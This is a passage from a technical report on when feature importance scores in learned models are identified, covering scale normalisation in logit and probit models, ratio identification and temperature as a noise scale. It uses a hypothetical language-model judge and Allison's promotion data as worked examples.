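# Identifiability limits of relative feature importance in learned models

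## What is a feature importance score, and when is it identified?

A feature importance score is a number that measures how strongly one input, or feature, of a learned model affects the model's output or accuracy. A feature might be income in a credit model, the activity of a gene in a medical model, or the length of an answer in a model that grades text. People use these scores because the models are usually too complicated to interpret directly.

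A chart of importance scores normally shows exact values, but the evidence behind it may determine much less, perhaps only that one feature is twice as important as another, or only which of them ranks higher. Importance known only as a ratio, a share of a total or a rank is called relative importance. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name of a specific conditional permutation method, but this report uses the term in the general sense. The theory of what evidence can and cannot determine is called identification, and it comes mostly from statistics and econometrics.

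### Scores and how to compute them

A model here is a function f that takes a list of features and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature attribution method as any map that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. This definition is broad enough to include a method that gives every feature a score of 7, so the meaning of a score has to come from the further conditions each method adds. Most methods need data as well as f.

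Take a judge model, which compares two answers to the same question and picks one. Suppose that three differences between the answers determine its choice: correctness (1 if only the first answer is correct, −1 if only the second is, 0 otherwise), length (in hundreds of words) and formatting (1 if only the first answer has headings and lists, −1 if only the second does, 0 otherwise). The judge forms a weighted sum, the index:

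s = 2 × correctness + 1 × length + 0.5 × formatting

A link function, here the logistic curve, then turns the index s into a probability. The judge picks the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If the answers differ only in that the first is correct, s is 2 and the judge picks it 88% of the time. If the first is only a hundred words longer, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is only better formatted, 62%. If the first answer is correct but plain, and the second is wrong but a hundred words longer and neatly formatted, s is 0.5 and the judge picks the first only 62% of the time. These numbers are invented, but researchers fit functions of this kind to real judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports logistic regressions for 19 language-model judges, using answer pairs from a collection of 50,013, with each judge's own choices as the labels.

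The simplest scores come directly from the function. In a linear model they are the coefficients, here 2, 1 and 0.5. In a nonlinear model they are gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in one feature. The gradient of the judge's probability with respect to correctness is 0.5 when the contest is even and about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when s is 2, but the gradients for the three features stay in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Scores also depend on units. Measuring length in single words instead of hundreds lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0.01 without changing any of the judge's choices.

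Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across a dataset, which breaks that feature's link with all other variables, and records how much the model's error rises. Removal methods such as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. The two methods can rank features differently, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows on a standard dataset of daily bike rentals. For a well-fitted random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days elapsed among the top six of 12 features, but in different orders.

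The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. SHAP is the family of methods that estimate it for model outputs. Features that have not yet been added still need values, which are usually drawn from a reference distribution. Integrated gradients instead uses a single reference input, the baseline. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. On the judge's index, with a baseline of no difference between the answers, both methods give each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference.

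Tree models have their own importance score, split gain, which adds up the improvement in fit at every split that uses the feature. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) classes both permutation importance and mean decrease in impurity, the common version of split gain, as heuristics. Drawing on earlier work by Scornet, the paper argues that these scores do not converge to a meaningful property of the population as the data grow. If that is right, there is no clear quantity for the evidence to identify.

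Some of these scores are local and concern one input, while others are global and concern many. An attribution is a local score, the part of one output that a method assigns to one feature. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) points out that most global scores are averages of scores for individual data points. Local and global scores can rank features differently without contradiction. If the first answer is correct, 300 words longer and formatted like the second, the attributions on the index are 2 for correctness, 3 for length and 0 for formatting. Length contributes most to this comparison even though correctness has the larger weight.

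### Identification and sampling error

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, combined with whatever assumptions one is willing to make. Two values of a quantity are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with that information and those assumptions. The quantity is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. Otherwise, the values observationally equivalent to the true one form its identified set.

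Suppose an analyst can only watch the judge work, and the formatting difference equals the length difference in every pair. The answer with headings is always exactly a hundred words longer, and answers with the same formatting have the same length. If the logistic curve is held fixed, the choices depend on length and formatting only through the sum of their weights, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Weights of 0 and 1.5 would produce the same choices, as would 1.5 and 0, or −1 and 2.5. The identified set for the length weight is the entire number line, so the analyst cannot tell whether extra length helps an answer or hurts it.

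As long as correctness varies separately, its weight of 2 is still identified, and so is the sum of 1.5. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state the general rule that a function of the parameters is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent cases, even if the parameters themselves differ. A ratio of parameters can therefore be identified when their sizes are not.

Assumptions can shrink the identified set. If the analyst assumes that neither weight is negative, the length weight must lie between 0 and 1.5. With better evidence, the analyst can find the length weight directly, by giving the judge new pairs that vary length while holding formatting constant. Whether a score is identified therefore always depends on the kind of evidence and the assumptions, and we can't answer that question without specifying both.

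More data of the same kind would not have helped, because it reduces sampling error but does not fix a failure of identification. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace this distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the variability of finite samples from the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". An analyst with 200 pairs might estimate the correctness weight at 1.7, and with 200,000 pairs would get very close to 2, but would know no more about the split between length and formatting.

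Sampling error can arise even when f is completely known. Goldwasser and Hooker note that SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input) rely on random draws, so a second run on the same prediction may rank different features as most important. More computation reduces this instability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction for interpretability research in general, separating estimation error, which standard statistical practice can address, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. It treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. That seems right for feature attribution, since a narrow error bar can make an arbitrary choice look very convincing.

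An identified parameter can still be estimated imprecisely. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study with an application to language models' decisions, includes a parameter that choices between lotteries identify in principle. At the study's realistic sample sizes, including those choices narrowed the parameter's confidence interval by only about 0.8% when the number of choices was held equal.

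### What the evidence may leave standing

When the full score is out of reach, some weaker fact about it may still be identified. In rough order, from the strongest claim to the weakest:

| What is known | What it means for the judge |
|---|---|
| Absolute size | A correct answer adds 2 to the index |
| Ratio | Correctness counts four times as much as formatting |
| Rank | Correctness comes first, then length, then formatting |
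| Sign | Extra length helps an answer |
| Zero or not | Formatting has some effect |

If a score is identified up to scale, meaning that it is known except for one common positive multiplier, then everything below the first row is also identified. The lower rows do not always imply one another. A ranking by magnitude does not determine signs, since weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 have the same ranking as the judge's actual weights. It is also common to know that two features both help without knowing which helps more.

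How much this matters depends on the use. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a scientist who uses a model of disease risk to choose which genes to study next. The ranking is enough for that, and the values matter little. But somebody who wants to know how much padding can make up for a wrong answer needs the ratio, which is 200 words for this judge.

Three separate problems can push a score down the table:

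- The scale of the output may be unknown, because choices depend on the weights only relative to the randomness of choice, so that weights of 4, 2 and 1 with twice the randomness would produce exactly the judge's choices.
- One function admits several scores, because each method has its own definition of importance.
- The same data admit several equally good models, and these may rely on different features.

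*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) explicitly includes the kind of multiplier involved in the scale problem. It gives each judge a factor for how sharply that judge responds to differences in quality. When the factor is large, small gaps in quality produce decisive preferences, and when it is near zero, the judge chooses almost at random.

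One function can yield several importance scores. For example, we can shuffle each of the judge's features in turn and use the mean squared change in the index as its score. If the three features are equally spread out in the data, this score is proportional to the square of the feature's weight, so the 4 : 2 : 1 ratio between the coefficients becomes 16 : 4 : 1. Both sets of figures are correct and give the same ranking, but correctness goes from four times as important as formatting to sixteen times, even though the judge hasn't changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of local methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

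Paillard and colleagues, following earlier authors, call disagreement between equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights, can be enough to cause it.

Full access to a model f removes some of this ambiguity. Someone with that access can determine the model's output scale, and can ignore rival models if the question is only about f. They must still choose between importance scores, because access to f does not determine which one to use.

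### The model or the data

A feature importance score can also have different targets. It can describe which features drive a particular model's outputs, or which features carry information about the outcome in the data the model learned from or the process that produced them. The two can give different answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). A version of the Shapley value that breaks the correlations between features gave BMI no importance, because the model does not use it. A version that preserves the correlations gave BMI some importance, because it is correlated with features that the model does use.

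Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. They prefer the first for loan applicants, who want to know what to change to satisfy a bank's model. In their test, resetting features to the average in the order ranked by the first version lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than using the second version's order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model the first version is the change that such a reset produces. They prefer the second version for biology. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version's ranking, which preserved correlations, recovered more of the 40.

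A feature can have a high importance score for a model even when it is unrelated to the target in the data. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with a target and a feature that are independent, both with variance 1, plus an exact copy of the feature. The model predicts the feature minus its copy, which is always zero, and its mean squared error is 1. When the feature is shuffled, the two no longer cancel and the error rises to 3, so the feature has a permutation importance of 2 although it contains no information about the target. The score correctly reflects that the model responds to the feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature and the target are related in the world.

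The second target also needs a more specific definition than "what matters in the data". A feature may be informative alone but add nothing once the others are known, as with a noisy copy of a better measurement. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know either which ones are associated with a disease or which ones are necessary for the best prediction. They argue that no single importance score can answer both questions.

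The model question has a definite answer for the judge, because length has a weight of 1. But suppose the judge learned from human labels that rewarded only correctness, and longer answers in the training set were more often correct. Then length predicts the human verdict by itself but adds nothing once we know which answer is correct. How well length predicts the verdict can also change with the dataset. According to *JudgeProfile*, always choosing the more verbose response matches the reference labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% of the time in another, partly because the labels reward different things and partly because of how the pairs were put together.

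## Why do choices and rankings often reveal only ratios of feature effects?

The judge model gives length a weight of 1, but someone who sees only its choices can't recover that number without assuming how random the choices are. The ratio of two weights is often easier to recover, sometimes even when the size and distribution of the noise are unknown.

### How the scale drops out

Suppose the judge forms a score for each pair of answers:

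score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length + w₃ × formatting + σ × ε

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, and ε is a random number drawn anew for each choice from a fixed distribution symmetric around zero. The positive scale parameter σ sets the size of the noise. The judge picks the first answer if the score is positive, and the analyst sees only the pick.

As before, s is the weighted sum without the noise. The judge picks the first answer when s + σε > 0. Dividing by σ gives s/σ + ε > 0, which happens with probability F(s/σ). Here F(t) is the probability that ε is below t. If ε has the standard logistic distribution, F is the logistic curve, and σ = 1 gives the judge's actual probabilities.

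Every weight enters this probability divided by σ. Unlimited choices would therefore reveal w₁/σ, w₂/σ and w₃/σ, but never σ itself. In a ratio of two weights the σ cancels:

(w₁/σ) / (w₂/σ) = w₁/w₂

Since σ is positive, the choices identify the weights up to scale, including their signs and order.

Rankings have the same limit. If the judge orders five answers by a noisy score for each, doubling every score, noise included, doesn't change the order. Neither does adding 10 to every score, so a ranking contains no information about the scale or overall level of the scores.

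Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, makes the same point about a richer model that sorts the options into groups and lets the amount of noise differ between groups. Hess's scales multiply the utilities, so a larger scale means less noise. The choice probabilities depend on the scales and the coefficients only through their products. The analyst must fix exactly one scale by convention, however many levels of grouping there are. The analyst can still learn the ratios of the other scales to the fixed one from choices, so choices contain information only about relative noise.

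*Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that a scale parameter can exist without being identifiable. Changing the amount of noise affects the judge's behaviour, but rescaling the weights would have the same effect.

The analyst can also measure some absolute effects by counting choices. If two answers are otherwise alike, being the only correct one raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 88%. But the analyst can't measure the 2 points that correctness adds to the hidden score. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, describe what can still be recovered as the direction of the weights, which measures how far one feature can substitute for another. For this judge, 200 extra words make up for a wrong answer.

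### Choosing a unit

To report numbers at all, the analyst has to pick a unit. These are some common conventions, applied to the judge:

| Convention | Correctness | Length | Formatting | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale set to 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Formatting weight set to 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared weights sum to 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

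All four rows give the same choice probabilities. Logistic regression implicitly uses the first convention. Probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, also sets its noise scale to 1. But standard normal noise has a standard deviation of 1, while standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so probit weights are usually smaller for the same choices.

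Fixing one feature's weight is useful when that feature has a natural unit. In a transport example, EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* sets the coefficient on cost to −1, so utility is in Swiss francs and the other coefficients are amounts that travellers would pay. The analyst then has to estimate the noise scale. This convention works only if the feature's weight is clearly different from zero and the analyst already knows its sign.

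A normalisation is harmless if readers know which one the analyst used. Hess notes that two software packages, Apollo and Biogeme, fit the same model with the same normalisation but report reciprocal values for the groups, so 0.5 in one is 2 in the other.

### When the link function is unknown

So far the analyst has known the distribution of the noise. If that distribution is unknown, the probability of picking the first answer is G(s) for some unknown curve G. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the features affect the outcome only through the weighted sum s. *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients* (Stoker, 1984) also applies the model to outcomes with a floor at zero and to outcomes changed by an unknown transformation.

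The ratios survive here because of the chain rule. The gradient of G(s) with respect to the features is

G′(s) × (w₁, w₂, w₃)

where G′(s) is the slope of the curve at s. The slope changes from one input to another, but it multiplies every weight equally, which is why the judge's gradients stay in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Their average has the same ratio. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, note that any weighted average of the gradients is proportional to the weights, as long as the multiplier isn't zero.

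G can also absorb any nonzero rescaling of the weights, including a negative one. Weights of −2, −1 and −0.5 with a mirror-image curve would produce exactly the judge's probabilities. The analyst therefore has to assume that G is increasing to conclude that extra length helps an answer.

Stoker found a way to average the gradient of G without first estimating G. If every length difference in the dataset rose slightly, the share of picks for the first answer would change by the average derivative times the size of the shift. The analyst can calculate the same change by leaving the pairs as they are and giving more weight to those that the shift would make more common. These weights depend only on how the features are distributed, so the average gradient is a covariance between the outcome and a function of the features.

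Powell and colleagues estimate an average of the gradient, weighted by the density of the features. For each feature, their estimator combines the slopes between pairs of observations (the difference in outcome divided by the difference in the feature) and gives little weight to pairs that are far apart. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the usual rate for an average, while estimates of the gradient at a single point converge more slowly.

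With many features this is still hard in practice, because few observations have close neighbours. Hristache, Juditsky and Spokoiny (2001), in *Direct estimation of the index coefficient in a single-index model*, report that the plain approach has this problem with more than two features. They start from a rough estimate of the direction, widen the neighbourhoods along directions in which the outcome barely changes, and then repeat the estimate at most about 2 log n times for n observations.

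Powell and colleagues also assume that the features vary continuously, that no feature is an exact function of the others, and that their density falls to zero at the edge of its range. The judge's features violate the first assumption, because correctness and formatting take only three values each. Stoker lets the analyst include discrete features when estimating the ratios among the continuous ones, but says that the method gives no information about the discrete features' coefficients. Length is the judge's only continuous feature, so there is no ratio to estimate.

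An analyst can use one continuous feature to measure the relative effects of the others. When only the first answer is correct and the answers are otherwise alike, the judge picks it 88% of the time. Among pairs with no difference in correctness, the analyst finds that a length difference of 200 words also gives 88%. If G is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply equal values of s, so w₁ = 2 × w₂, whatever the shape of G. This is why identification results for choice models often require a continuous feature with a wide enough range.

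### When the link function is wrong

Most analysts assume a link and fit it. They can still get the right ratios when that link is wrong, if the features meet a certain condition. Duan and Li show that ordinary least squares regression, which assumes a straight line, recovers the direction of the weights whatever the true link is, provided that the average of each feature, among inputs with the same index, is a linear function of the index. Features with a joint normal distribution meet this condition. For such features, the reweighting in Stoker's method is linear in the features, and his estimator reduces to least squares.

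The condition is strict, and Stoker quotes Ruud, who called conditions of this kind "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Small violations cause limited error. Duan and Li bound the error in terms of how nonlinear those feature averages are and how well the linear regression fits. *Slicing Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) likewise finds, for a related method that needs no link function, that the bias is small when the feature distribution is nearly elliptical, meaning that its contours of equal density are nearly ellipses.

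Features with only a few values can violate the condition badly. Suppose each pair has one correct answer and one incorrect answer, one answer is always a hundred words longer, and both have the same formatting. The first answer is equally often correct and longer, correct and shorter, incorrect and longer, or incorrect and shorter, and the judge picks it 95%, 73%, 27%, and 5% of the time, respectively. A linear regression on unlimited data gives coefficients of 0.342 for correctness and 0.111 for length, a ratio of 3.1. Probit gives a ratio of 2.2, and logistic regression gives the true ratio of 2.

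All three models reproduce the four rates exactly, so no test of fit could distinguish them. Any rising curve that treats the two answers symmetrically would fit equally well, and depending on the curve, the ratio could be any number above 1. Logistic regression recovers the correct ratio only because the judge's noise is logistic. For more varied features, Stoker suggests using ratios from the average-derivative method as a benchmark for choosing between logit and probit.

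### Choices without noise

Now suppose σ is zero, so the judge always picks the answer that s favours. The analyst gives the judge a pair in which only the first answer is correct, but it is 100 words shorter. If the judge picks the first answer, then w₁ − w₂ > 0. If the first answer is 300 words shorter and the judge rejects it, then w₁ − 3w₂ < 0. Since the judge also prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers, w₂ is positive, so w₁/w₂ lies between 1 and 3.

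Comparing more pairs narrows the range for the ratio. The judge would still pick the correct answer if it were 150 words shorter, but would reject it if it were 250 words shorter, so the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.5. Testing gaps of 199 and 201 words narrows the range to between 1.99 and 2.01. This requires no assumption about a link function, because there is no noise to model.

Engineers study the same problem in one-bit compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from the signs of weighted sums. *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) describes each sign as placing the unknown signal on one side of a flat boundary, and every signal in the remaining region fits the observations. For the judge, each boundary is a plane through zero in the space of possible weights. If one set of weights fits all the choices, ten times those weights fits them too, so more pairs can narrow the direction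 of the weights but not their size.

*One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) also recovers the size by comparing the sums with thresholds other than zero. In the judge's case, the analyst would need to add a known bonus to the second answer's score. The judge would then pick the first answer only if s exceeded the bonus, and the analyst could measure the weights in units of the bonus.

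Noisy comparisons can provide more information than noise-free ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much comparisons between courses of action reveal about the underlying reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Noise-free comparisons always leave the reward's scale undetermined. If the noise is logistic, the comparisons can identify the scale, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in reward.

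This does not contradict the cancellation of σ, because Skalse and colleagues take the noise parameter as given. Doubling both the noise and every reward would leave their choice probabilities unchanged. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes in this way.

### Features with only a few values

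The narrowing procedure worked because the analyst could vary length in small steps. Many datasets instead record only which of two answers has more of an attribute. *JudgeProfile*, for instance, codes every attribute as −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the judge's three features all use this coding, so length now records only which answer is longer, and the judge chooses without noise, using weights of 2, 1 and 0.5.

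Each choice then compares whole weights with one another, never 1.5 or 2.5 times a weight. Even if the analyst sees every possible combination, the choices establish only that all three weights are positive, that length counts more than formatting, and that correctness counts more than the other two together. Weights of 10, 3 and 1 pass the same tests. The ratio of correctness to length could be anything above 1, and more data of this kind would never narrow it. (An exact tie would, but ties require the weights to balance perfectly.)

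The analyst learns even less if the features never take the value 0. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, give the example of weights (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2). If each feature is always −1 or 1, the larger weight decides every choice, so the two sets of weights produce identical answers. The same happens to our judge, because the weight on correctness (2) is more than the other weights combined (1 + 0.5). Correctness therefore settles every comparison, and the analyst can't tell whether length helps or hurts.

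The same paper shows that this is an extreme case. If no single weight is large compared with the whole set, and the features vary independently, we can still approximately recover the direction from the signs. A judge with dozens of weights of similar size would therefore be much easier to study than one dominated by correctness. The independence condition is harder to meet, since longer answers also tend to be more detailed.

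When features are discrete, noise helps only to the extent that the analyst trusts a model of it. *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (Komarova, 2013) uses Charles Manski's weak assumption that the noise has a median of zero for every combination of features, though its spread and shape can vary with the features. The judge then picks the first answer more than half the time exactly when s is positive. The size of that majority gives the analyst no further information about the weights, since the noise may be smaller for some pairs than for others. The analyst therefore learns no more from a noisy judge than from a noise-free one that always picks the noisy judge's more frequent answer.

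For this setting, Komarova derives sharp bounds on the weights, the tightest that the evidence and the assumption allow. Standard estimators may not reach these bounds. In *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023) find that when the features are discrete, classical methods, including Manski's, converge to a region larger than the identified set. In an earlier draft, *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, Komarova (2009) complains that some practitioners never check whether their data meet the conditions for an exact answer.

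A logistic regression on such data still gives one number per feature, possibly to several decimal places. That precision comes from assuming a logistic curve. The assumption may be reasonable, but the analyst should say that the ratios depend on it.

### Separable choices and penalties

Logistic regression has no finite best weights when the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. Fitting maximizes the probability of the observed choices, and with separable data, larger weights can always increase it. Suppose the closest choice has an s of 1 in favour of the answer picked, so the model gives that choice a probability of 73%. Doubling all the weights raises this to 88%, and doubling them again raises it to 98%. The probabilities of the other observed choices rise too, so the estimates grow until the software stops.

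This is another form of the scale problem. A logistic model would produce noiseless choices if its weights were infinitely large, so fitting the model to such choices pushes the weights toward infinity.

A penalty on large weights stops the growth. With the common L2 penalty, fitting minimises half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the total prediction error, where the analyst chooses C. If only correctness varies, always by one unit, and the judge always picks the correct answer, then with C = 1 the fitted weight is about 1.6 for 10 pairs, 3.4 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000, even though the judge behaves the same way in all three datasets. Using C = 10 with 100 pairs also gives 5.2, because multiplying C by ten has the same effect as counting each pair ten times.

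The penalty therefore sets the size of the weights and can also set their ratios. As the penalty weakens, the fitted direction approaches the one that, among weights with a given sum of squares, keeps the closest choice as far as possible from a tie. For three features coded −1, 0 and 1, with every combination present, that direction is 4:2:1 for the noise-free judge. This matches the judge's own ratios, but a judge with weights of 10, 3 and 1 makes the same choices and would also get 4:2:1.

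Real choices are usually noisy enough to prevent perfect separation, at least when there are many more choices than features. A penalty still shrinks the weights towards zero, but less as the data grow. Its effect on each feature also depends on the feature's units. A length weight of 0.01 per word adds little to the penalty, while the equivalent weight of 1 per hundred words adds much more.

### Where ratios break down

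A single ratio exists only if the weights are the same for every input. Suppose the judge always gives correctness a weight of 2, but gives length a weight of 0.5 on factual questions and 2 on requests for essays. Correctness is then worth 400 words on a factual question and 100 words on an essay. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the average of the ratios is 2.5, but the ratio of the average weights is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Neither is a trade-off the judge makes on any input.

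The average gradient still exists in such cases, but its ratios no longer have a simple meaning. Stoker covers one intermediate case, in which the outcome depends on two separate weighted sums. Each sum has its own unknown multiplier, so the analyst can compare features only within the same sum.

Ratios are also unstable when the denominator may be zero. Suppose an analyst estimates the correctness weight at 2 (standard error 0.2) and the formatting weight at 0.5 (standard error 0.1), with uncorrelated errors. The estimated ratio is 4. Fieller's method gives a confidence interval by keeping every value r for which w₁ − r × w₃ could plausibly be zero. At the 95% level, the interval runs from 2.7 to 6.8.

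If the standard error for formatting is 0.3 instead, its weight could plausibly be zero. Fieller's confidence set then includes every ratio above 1.8 and every ratio below −22.7. This strange set is correct because a formatting weight just above zero gives a very large positive ratio, and one just below zero gives a very large negative ratio. The usual approximation, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, would hide the problem because it always produces a finite interval.

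Inverting the ratio often solves this problem. With the same estimates, the interval for the ratio of formatting's weight to correctness's weight is bounded, running from −0.04 to 0.56. An analyst comparing several features should therefore use a large, precisely estimated weight as the denominator and avoid setting a weak feature's weight to 1.

### When the analyst can read the numbers

The scale problem arises because a choice reveals only the sign of a hidden score. An analyst who can read the score itself doesn't have this problem. If the judge's software returns s, the analyst can compare two answers that differ only in correctness, see that s changes from 0 to 2, and conclude that the weight of correctness is 2 in the units of s, with no normalisation needed.

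Reading the probability works nearly as well. A change from 50% to 88% is an absolute effect on that output, and converting the probabilities to log-odds gives 0 and 2 again. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the judge's hidden noise is logistic, because log-odds are just another way of writing the probability. Skalse and colleagues found something similar for reward functions. An observer who sees the exact total reward for each course of action may still not know how it is divided between the steps, but does know the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them all by a constant would change the totals.

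## Can the size of a feature's effect be compared between two models?

Suppose a second judge has weights of 1 for correctness, 0.5 for length and 0.25 for formatting, half those of the first judge. Both judges rank the features in the same order, and for both, 200 extra words make up for a wrong answer. But when two answers differ only in correctness, the first judge picks the correct one 88% of the time and the second picks it 73% of the time.

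The second judge's smaller fitted weight on correctness may mean that correctness affects it less, that its choices are more random, or some of each. The first judge's weights with twice the noise (σ = 2 instead of 1) would give exactly the same probabilities as the second judge's fitted weights.

### Temperature as a noise scale

With a language model, the user can often set the amount of randomness. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the first judge is a language model that replies with one of two labels. Its logits are z₁ for the first answer and z₂ for the second, and z₁ − z₂ = s. Sampling at temperature τ divides every logit by τ before the softmax. Among replies that use one of the two labels, this gives

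P(first) = e^(z₁/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₂/τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/τ))

At temperature 1, this is the first judge's usual logistic curve. At temperature 2, the judge's choices depend on

s/2 = 1 × correctness + 0.5 × length + 0.25 × formatting

which is the second judge's index. Sampling the first judge at temperature 2 therefore produces the second judge, although nothing in the model has changed.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states the general result that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding random noise of a particular shape, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and picking the largest total. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the label with the highest logit, so our two judges would make identical choices.

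Real models roughly follow this pattern. In a simulated shopping task, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that temperatures below 1 exaggerated the dominant brand's market share, while those above 1 made the shares more even. The probabilities the model assigned when choosing also became more even above 1. This can happen when a model writes text before choosing, because it samples that text at the higher temperature too, and the text influences its choice. Dividing the weights by τ is exact only if the model samples nothing before the label.

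*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted average preferences to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between temperatures. This is good evidence that relative preferences stay nearly the same when the temperature changes. The correlation does not measure the size of the preferences, because it would be the same if every fitted value were halved.

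### Allison's biochemists

The analyst usually doesn't know how noisy human decisions are. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) studied 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors at American universities. He fitted separate logistic regressions for men and women to predict whether a scientist would be promoted to associate professor in a given year.

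| Feature | Weight for men | Weight for women | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as assistant professor (duration) | 1.91 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| Duration squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of current department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 |

Every weight in the table is closer to zero for women. At face value, each additional article raises a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 3.5%, as if women got less credit for their publications. Only the difference in the article weights is statistically significant. The difference in the duration weights, 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, could be due to chance.

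Allison offers another explanation. Suppose promotion depends on a noisy hidden score, as the judge's choices do. The noise includes everything the analyst hasn't measured. If these unmeasured factors vary more among women, σ is larger for women and all their fitted weights shrink. Allison thought this plausible because earlier research had found that women's scientific careers followed more varied paths.

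To test this, he assumed that the true weights were the same for both sexes and let only the noise differ. The fitted σ for women was about 1.35 times that for men. Letting every weight differ did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.13). When he let only the article weight and the noise differ, the gap in article weight between men and women was 0.031, with a standard error of 0.017, and was no longer significant. He concluded that unequal noise could readily account for the apparent difference.

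This shows only that unequal noise is a possible explanation. If noise were the only difference, all the ratios in the last column would be equal apart from sampling error. They range from 0.25 to 0.86, and with only 177 women, a p-value of 0.13 is weak evidence that the true weights are the same. Allison warned against drawing substantive conclusions from the example. He noted that models of the same promotions with more features showed no general tendency for men to have larger weights.

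Another problem would remain even with unlimited data. In a teaching handout also titled *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Williams (2024) fitted the biochemist data with a model that Hauser and Andrew had developed to study how family background affects progress through school. This model keeps the noise equal across groups and multiplies all the effects in one group by a common factor. It fitted exactly as well as Allison's model and produced the same estimate, a reduction of 26%. In Allison's model, unmeasured factors vary more among women, while in Hauser and Andrew's, every qualification counts 26% less when the candidate is a woman, which many readers would call discrimination. The promotion records can't distinguish between these two explanations.

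### Leaving out an unrelated feature

Weights can also differ because two analysts have measured different things. Suppose the first judge sees pairs of answers with the same formatting, one of which is always 200 words longer. The longer answer is equally likely to be first or second, regardless of which answers are correct. When only the first answer is correct, the judge picks it 98% of the time if it is longer and 50% of the time if it is shorter, or 74% overall.

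An analyst who records length recovers the correctness weight of 2. An analyst who doesn't record length sees only the 74%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.05. This is close to the second judge's weight of 1, even though the judge, its temperature and the pairs have not changed.

In linear regression, leaving out length would not have changed the correctness weight, because the two features are unrelated. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains why logistic regression is different. The omitted feature becomes part of the noise, and the regression always reports weights in units of the noise. If the omitted feature is unrelated to the included one, the fitted weight is approximately

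w₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + w₂² × variance of the omitted feature))

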